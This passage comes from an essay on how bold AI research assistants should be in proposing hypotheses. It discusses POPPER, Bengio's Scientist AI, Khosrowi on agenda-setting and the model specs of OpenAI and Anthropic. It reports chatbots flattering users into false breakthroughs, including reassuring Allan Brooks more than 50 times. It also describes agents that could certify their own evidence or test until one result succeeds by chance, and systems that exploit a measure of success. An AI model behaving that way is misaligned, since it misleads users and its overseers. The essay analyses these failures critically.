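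The fixed thresholds also work badly for bold hypotheses. The receptor hypothesis starts at 5%, well inside the range for refutation. Evidence that tripled its probability to 15% would support it, but the agent could mark it as refuted. A better rule would depend on how far the evidence moved the probability, and in which direction.

The protocol also depends on a capable model. On the crystal question used for the comparison, GPT-5.5 proposed an average of 14.7 hypotheses and settled all of them, while GPT-5.4-mini proposed an average of 6.7 and left 36% unsettled. In one of its three runs, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran calculations but never attached the results to any hypothesis.

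### Testing until the evidence is strong enough

POPPER, the system described in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, does not leave the final decision to the agent. One agent designs a test that could count against the hypothesis. A second rates the test's relevance, and the system discards the test if the rating is too low. Otherwise, a third agent runs it on the data. The first agent then designs another test, taking into account which earlier ones worked and which did not, and the process repeats until the system reaches a fixed limit.

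If an agent ran up to five independent tests of a false hypothesis, each with a 5% false-positive rate, and accepted the hypothesis as soon as one succeeded, it would accept it 23% of the time. POPPER instead combines the results and compares the combined result with a threshold set in advance, so an agent can't keep testing until one test succeeds by chance and then report only that test.

The crystal agent's register lets the agent certify its own evidence, so it could count an easy test as a hard one. The relevance check addresses this weakness, but a language model still rates the relevance. If the model approves tests that a false hypothesis would usually pass, the combined result will look stronger than it is.

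The threshold also limits only the risk of accepting a false hypothesis. A true hypothesis can fall short of it because the data are too few or the tests too weak, as in the trial where patients forgot their capsules. If POPPER reaches its limit without enough evidence, the hypothesis is unconfirmed rather than refuted, and someone still has to decide whether another test is worth running.

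## Who should set the level of risk: the developer, the user or the model?

Whoever runs POPPER sets its limit on false positives before the first test. When a scientist asks a chatbot for a hypothesis, nobody sets the level of risk so explicitly. The developer has already influenced how bold the answer will be through training, the user can ask for something bolder or safer, and the model determines whatever they leave open. Writers on AI in science disagree about who should have the most say.

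### Building systems that seek surprise

Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, want developers to turn curiosity, surprise and novelty into quantities that a program can maximise. One of their examples is video games, where the score in many games changes too rarely to teach a program much. Researchers therefore rewarded programs for taking actions whose results the programs could not yet predict, and the programs learned to play many games without using the score.

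Mario Krenn's software designs physics experiments. It found more than a dozen designs for gravitational-wave detectors that should, in theory, be more sensitive, even though hundreds of researchers had already worked on such detectors for decades. Krenn's team could calculate that the designs would work, but after half a year of analysis they still did not understand why.

A related argument is that better prediction won't produce new concepts. In *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, Djajadikerta gives the example of William Farr, who found that deaths in London's 1849 cholera outbreak fell with height above the Thames. Farr blamed bad air, which he thought collected in low places. A model trained on his records could have predicted which districts would suffer most in the next outbreak, but the records contained nothing about microbes, so the model would not have arrived at germ theory.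 Djajadikerta fears a "hypernormal science" that keeps improving its predictions within accepted theories while losing the ability to ask new kinds of question.

But surprise is a poor goal by itself. A program rewarded for encountering things it can't predict can get stuck watching random static, which it will never learn to predict. Djajadikerta considers simplicity and good analogies signs of a promising theory, but admits that J. J. Thomson's "plum pudding" model of the atom, with electrons scattered through a ball of positive charge, had both and was wrong.

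Thomson's model was worth proposing because physicists learned a great deal by refuting it, but an assistant that stated it as fact would have misled people. The case for seeking surprise is therefore about which hypotheses a system should propose, not how confidently it should assert them. Krenn and Champion expect people to set the broad direction of science and allocate its resources, and they don't want machines to take charge of it.

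### Trustworthy explanations first

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has a different worry, that AI systems which pursue goals could escape human control. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety". In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would answer questions by averaging over those theories, weighted by their probability. The system would suggest experiments likely to distinguish between the theories, people would run them, and the results would go back into the data.

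This design allows bold hypotheses. The system can keep a theory that has a 5% chance of being true, as long as it reports that probability. It also gives shorter theories a higher prior probability, halving the prior for each extra bit of length. A theory that is ten bits longer than its rival must therefore make the observed data 1,024 times as probable for the two to end up equally likely. Short theories can be bold. For example, "all planets move in circles" takes fewer numbers to specify than "all planets move in ellipses", and it rules out more possible orbits.

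Bengio and colleagues would favour the experiments that yield the most information. This is a weaker part of their approach, because it leaves out the value of each answer and the cost of each test, which someone would have to supply.

In *The Scientist AI*, later work from Bengio's organisation LawZero, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) divide the system into a generator and an estimator. The generator can speculate freely, and even produce misleading arguments, because the neutral estimator judges its proposals. They also rewrite the training text so that "the Earth is flat" becomes a record that a particular person said so. The estimator then has to work out whether the claim is true, so repetition should count for less. This might make the system less inclined to favour scientific consensus, though they have not tested it on research hypotheses.

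If two theories fit the data equally well, the system proposed by Bengio and his colleagues averages over both. It doesn't look for an experiment that would decide between them unless a scientist asks for one. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, reports that critics also doubt the approach would be as sound in practice as in theory, and think it may arrive too late to matter.

### Should a machine choose what is worth pursuing?

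A calibrated system could still lead science in a bad direction. In *Automating Pursuitworthiness*, the philosopher Donal Khosrowi distinguishes systems that carry out a task from those that help set the agenda. AlphaFold works on a problem people chose, predicting the shapes of proteins, while a system that recommends hypotheses influences which problems people choose.

Such a system might speed up research that people would have done anyway, or lead them to good projects they would have missed. It might also draw them into worthless projects or away from valuable ones. Khosrowi argues that the usual test, whether the system can predict discoveries, can't distinguish these effects once scientists are using the system. Suppose the system predicts that ten laboratories will study the interleukin-6 receptor, and ten laboratories read the prediction and do so. The prediction was accurate, but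 nobody has learned whether the receptor was worth studying. To find out, researchers would need to compare these laboratories with others that had not seen the prediction.

Even an accurate forecast of what scientists would have done without the assistant is a poor recommendation, because they may be likely to study a link between two ideas just because a funder likes it or the right people already know each other. Khosrowi calls it a naturalistic fallacy to infer that an idea is worth pursuing because scientists are likely to pursue it. Which truths matter also depends on human needs, such as which diseases people most want to cure.

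An obvious compromise is for people to set the goals and for the machine to work within them. Khosrowi raises four problems with this:

- Scientists often discover what they value during the research, so they can't state all their goals at the start.
- A system's recommendations may contain hidden preferences that conflict with the stated goals.
- Scientists under pressure to publish may accept the recommendations without much thought.
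- Existing systems don't let users make recommendations conditional on their values.

The last problem is the easiest to solve, since a scientist can describe her goals to a chatbot in ordinary language and revise them as she learns. Khosrowi accepts that Co-Scientist may partly avoid the problem. Hidden preferences are harder, because she can't correct for a bias she doesn't know about. Khosrowi takes no final position on whether machines should help to set agendas. An assistant kept out of agenda-setting still wouldn't be neutral, since even an unranked list of five hypotheses leaves out all the others.

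### Letting the user choose

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company wants its models to follow instructions instead of their own idea of what is good for society, out of respect for human autonomy and intellectual freedom. Benefiting humanity is OpenAI's goal, but "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously".

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes a similar division of work for biomedicine, where tests are slow and costly and settle only part of a question. Scientists choose which experiments to pursue. The AI keeps reviewing the hypotheses as results arrive and records which hypothesis led to which result.

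Letting users choose makes sense because they know what they would gain from a success and lose from a failure. But they should control only which hypotheses they see. If the pharmacologist asks for something bolder, the assistant can offer the receptor hypothesis while still putting its probability at 5%.

Users also can't accept a risk on behalf of other people. Krenn and Champion mention that an artificial scientist might accidentally discover an easily reproduced bioweapon, and Bengio and colleagues would screen proposed experiments for harm. This limit on dangerous experiments is no reason to withhold an idea just because it is probably false.

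The biggest practical difficulty is that many users never state a preference. They get whatever the developer chose as the default.

### What the developers' rules say

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence. It says that truth-seeking may require disagreeing with experts, and asks Claude to examine speculative ideas critically instead of offering "empty validation". It also discourages answers that are "deliberately vague". It doesn't count brainstorming as lying, so Claude can propose an idea it thinks is probably false.

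These rules would let a model give the receptor hypothesis a 5% chance but not state it as fact. They would also count against a hedge too vague to refute. But a model could follow all of them and still propose only truisms, because they cover how it presents a claim, not how much the claim should rule out. The company's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, says the document offers advice on trade-offs, such as balancing honesty with compassion. The document leaves the trade-off between a likely hypothesis and an informative one to Claude's judgement.

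OpenAI has changed its rules more than once. In the version that Mowshowitz summarises in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, "Express uncertainty" and "Be creative" were guidelines, the weakest kind of rule, which the context of a conversation could override. The rules against lying and flattery were one level higher. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also ranked a confident right answer as the best outcome and a confident wrong answer as the worst, and it ranked no answer above a hedged wrong one. Like a penalty for wrong answers, this ranking would encourage a model asked for a hypothesis to stay silent instead of offering a clearly labelled long shot.

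The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec organises its rules around five values and drops much of the detailed style guidance. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain of. OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers who build on its models direct their own applications within those limits, and users direct the work. A drug company could therefore build an assistant that offers its chemists long-shot hypotheses, while a health app could keep to established findings.

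OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* relies on the model's "good judgment" when instructions don't cover a situation. Instructions often don't cover open research questions, because the person asking rarely says how much risk is welcome. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new document similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases.

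### False breakthroughs

The case for a cautious default is strongest when users can't check an idea themselves. In August 2025 the *New York Times* reported on Allan Brooks, a recruiter who had spent about 300 hours in three weeks discussing mathematics with ChatGPT. The chatbot persuaded him that he had invented a new kind of mathematics that could break widely used encryption, and he wrote to the authorities to warn them. He asked it more than 50 times whether the work was real, and each time it reassured him. He changed his mind after describing the theory to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was true close to zero.

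A month earlier, the *Wall Street Journal* had described a man who asked ChatGPT to find flaws in his theory of faster-than-light travel. ChatGPT told him the theory was sound, and he was later treated in hospital for mania. Such stories became common enough that a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong was titled *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*. It advises people to start a new conversation with a different model and ask it to assess their idea.

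In both cases the chatbot did harm by expressing confidence. Brooks would have been much safer if ChatGPT had called his theory almost certainly wrong and named a calculation that would show it. A vague answer that the theory "may have some applications" might have encouraged him further. These episodes are good evidence against flattery and overconfidence, but weaker evidence against offering unlikely hypotheses that are labelled as unlikely.

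Labels don't protect everyone, though. Some of the chatbot users whom Warren and colleagues interviewed misunderstood confidence percentages, and a lay person who mistakes a long shot for a finding usually can't discover the mistake by testing it in a laboratory. Suppose 990 lay people and ten researchers send the same question. If a long shot gives each researcher an expected gain of 3, and one lay person in ten mistakes it for a finding and loses h, the researchers gain 30 in total and the lay people lose 99h. A long shot is then the better default only if h is below about 0.3.

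Anthropic's constitution recommends a similar exercise, in which Claude imagines everyone who might plausibly send a message and looks for the best policy for the whole group. With these numbers, a cautious default could easily be the best policy, but the researchers would lose their gain of 30 if it applied to everyone. An assistant that starts with the evidence and offers long-shot hypotheses to anyone who asks could keep most of that gain, provided researchers know they can ask.

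### One default for everyone

A cautious default in a popular assistant affects everyone who uses it, while a cautious scientist affects only a few projects. The default's mistakes don't cancel out across users because they all lean toward caution.

Suppose 50 scientists each have a 90% chance of overlooking a particular true hypothesis. If they choose independently, the chance that all of them overlook it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If they all follow one assistant that has a 90% chance of overlooking it, the chance that they all overlook it is 90%, however many scientists there are.

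Errors in probability estimates also fail to average out when everyone relies on the same model. If 100 people make independent estimates that are typically off by 20 percentage points, with no shared bias, their average will typically be off by about 2. If they all copy one model's estimate, their average will be as far off as that estimate. Anthropic's constitution makes the general point that, because every copy of a model has the same weights, "consistent mistakes compound".

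Djajadikerta sees early signs of this narrowing in an analysis of 41 million papers. Scientists who used AI published more and received more citations, but as a group they covered a range of topics about 5% narrower. Djajadikerta suggests that AI draws researchers towards problems with plenty of data. If so, the narrowing depends partly on where AI tools work well, and a bolder chatbot might not reverse it.

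Human scientists aren't independent of one another either. They read the same journals and apply to the same funders, and most geophysicists rejected continental drift before AI assistants existed. A developer who finds a fault in a shared default can correct it for everyone in a single update, which isn't possible with a shared human prejudice. But someone has to notice the fault first, and that is harder if nobody works without the assistant.

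Making the default bolder would not solve the problem, because if every laboratory receives the same daring hypothesis, they will all test it and neglect the others. Kitcher's example of the chemists illustrates why a community needs its members to try different approaches.

### Varying the risk

An AI system could spread work across several experiments by choosing its recommendations partly at random. Bengio and colleagues would train a program to suggest each experiment with a probability that rises with the information it is expected to yield. Suppose ten laboratories each ask which of three experiments to run, and the experiments are expected to yield 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 bits. An assistant that always recommended the best experiment would send all ten laboratories to the first. If the probabilities were proportional to the expected information, about five laboratories would run the first,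 three the second and two the third.

Developers could also vary the systems themselves. Krenn and Champion suggest testing different rules for doing science in simulated worlds and keeping a diverse set of the successful ones. They warn that a rule might succeed by exploiting the measure of success. Djajadikerta proposes comparing populations of AI agents that work under different conditions, such as in small isolated teams or large connected ones. Neither proposal has results yet, and rules that succeed in a simulated world may fail in the real one.

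Separating the proposer from the critic addresses a different problem. Fornasiere and colleagues' estimator could stop a wild idea from reaching the user with too much confidence, but it can't supply an idea that the generator didn't produce. The proposer and critic also need to be independent enough to disagree. Brooks's repeated questions to ChatGPT gave him little protection because he was asking the same model in the same conversation.

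The estimator's answer also must not depend on what people will do with it, so Fornasiere and colleagues would train it without feedback about the consequences of its predictions. If training penalised the estimator whenever a laboratory wasted money on a failed hypothesis, it could learn to report a 1% chance for a hypothesis that had a 5% chance of being true.

The choice of hypothesis should depend on the consequences of being right or wrong, and users can state these in their instructions. A pharmacologist might write how much a confirmed mechanism is worth to her company and how much a test costs, and the assistant could then look for hypotheses likely enough to be confirmed that the expected gain exceeds the cost of the test. Kalai and colleagues' open rubrics apply the same idea to factual questions by stating how answers will be scored.

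### One question, three users

Suppose a patient with arthritis, a doctoral student looking for a thesis topic, and the software of an automated laboratory each ask an assistant what the pharmacologist's new compound might do to inflammation. The patient has read about the compound, which has not yet been tried in people. The laboratory can run hundreds of binding tests a week. The table shows what each user would get if the assistant strictly followed each position. The writers who want AI to seek surprise have research in mind, so the patient's answer in the first row extends their view beyond research.

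| Position | Patient | Doctoral student | Automated laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seek surprise | The receptor hypothesis, as an exciting possibility | The receptor hypothesis, or a new way of classifying such compounds | The hypotheses whose results would change beliefs most |
| Explain reliably first | What is known and unknown, with a 50% chance that the compound lowers C-reactive protein | Several rival explanations with probabilities, and an experiment to separate them | A varied set of informative experiments for people to approve |
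| Leave the agenda to people | The evidence, and a question about what matters most to her | The evidence for several topics, with no verdict on which is most worthwhile | Tests that serve a goal set by scientists, and a note of what the search leaves out |
| Let the user choose | Whatever she asks for, or the default if she doesn't say | Long shots or safe topics, as requested | Every hypothesis above the laboratory's stated threshold |

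The patient has to decide about treatment, and the receptor hypothesis is barely relevant to that decision. She most needs to know that nobody has shown the compound to be safe or effective in people, and that she should not change her medicine because of it. If she asks how the compound might work, the assistant can describe the receptor hypothesis and say that it is probably wrong.

If the student's thesis depended entirely on the receptor hypothesis, it would probably lose its main claim. The assistant could suggest running the quick binding test first and building the thesis on whether the compound lowers the protein at all. The odds that it does are even, and either answer would be useful.

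The laboratory can be much bolder. Say a binding test costs 0.1 and learning that a compound binds is worth 5. If a compound has a 15% chance of binding, the expected gain from testing it is 0.15 × 5 − 0.1, or 0.65, so the laboratory should run the test. It could do the same for hundreds of other unlikely compounds, as long as scientists decide which diseases to work on and check what the software does with positive results.

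All three users should get the same 5% figure if they ask about the receptor hypothesis, but they should hear different things first, and it may be unclear which of them is asking. Under OpenAI's new rules, models should use the conversation and any stored memories to work out what a person wants, but a first message may contain no clues. It is then safer to start with the patient's answer. A student can take a minute to ask for more, but a patient given the laboratory's list might mistake a hundred unlikely hypotheses for medical advice.
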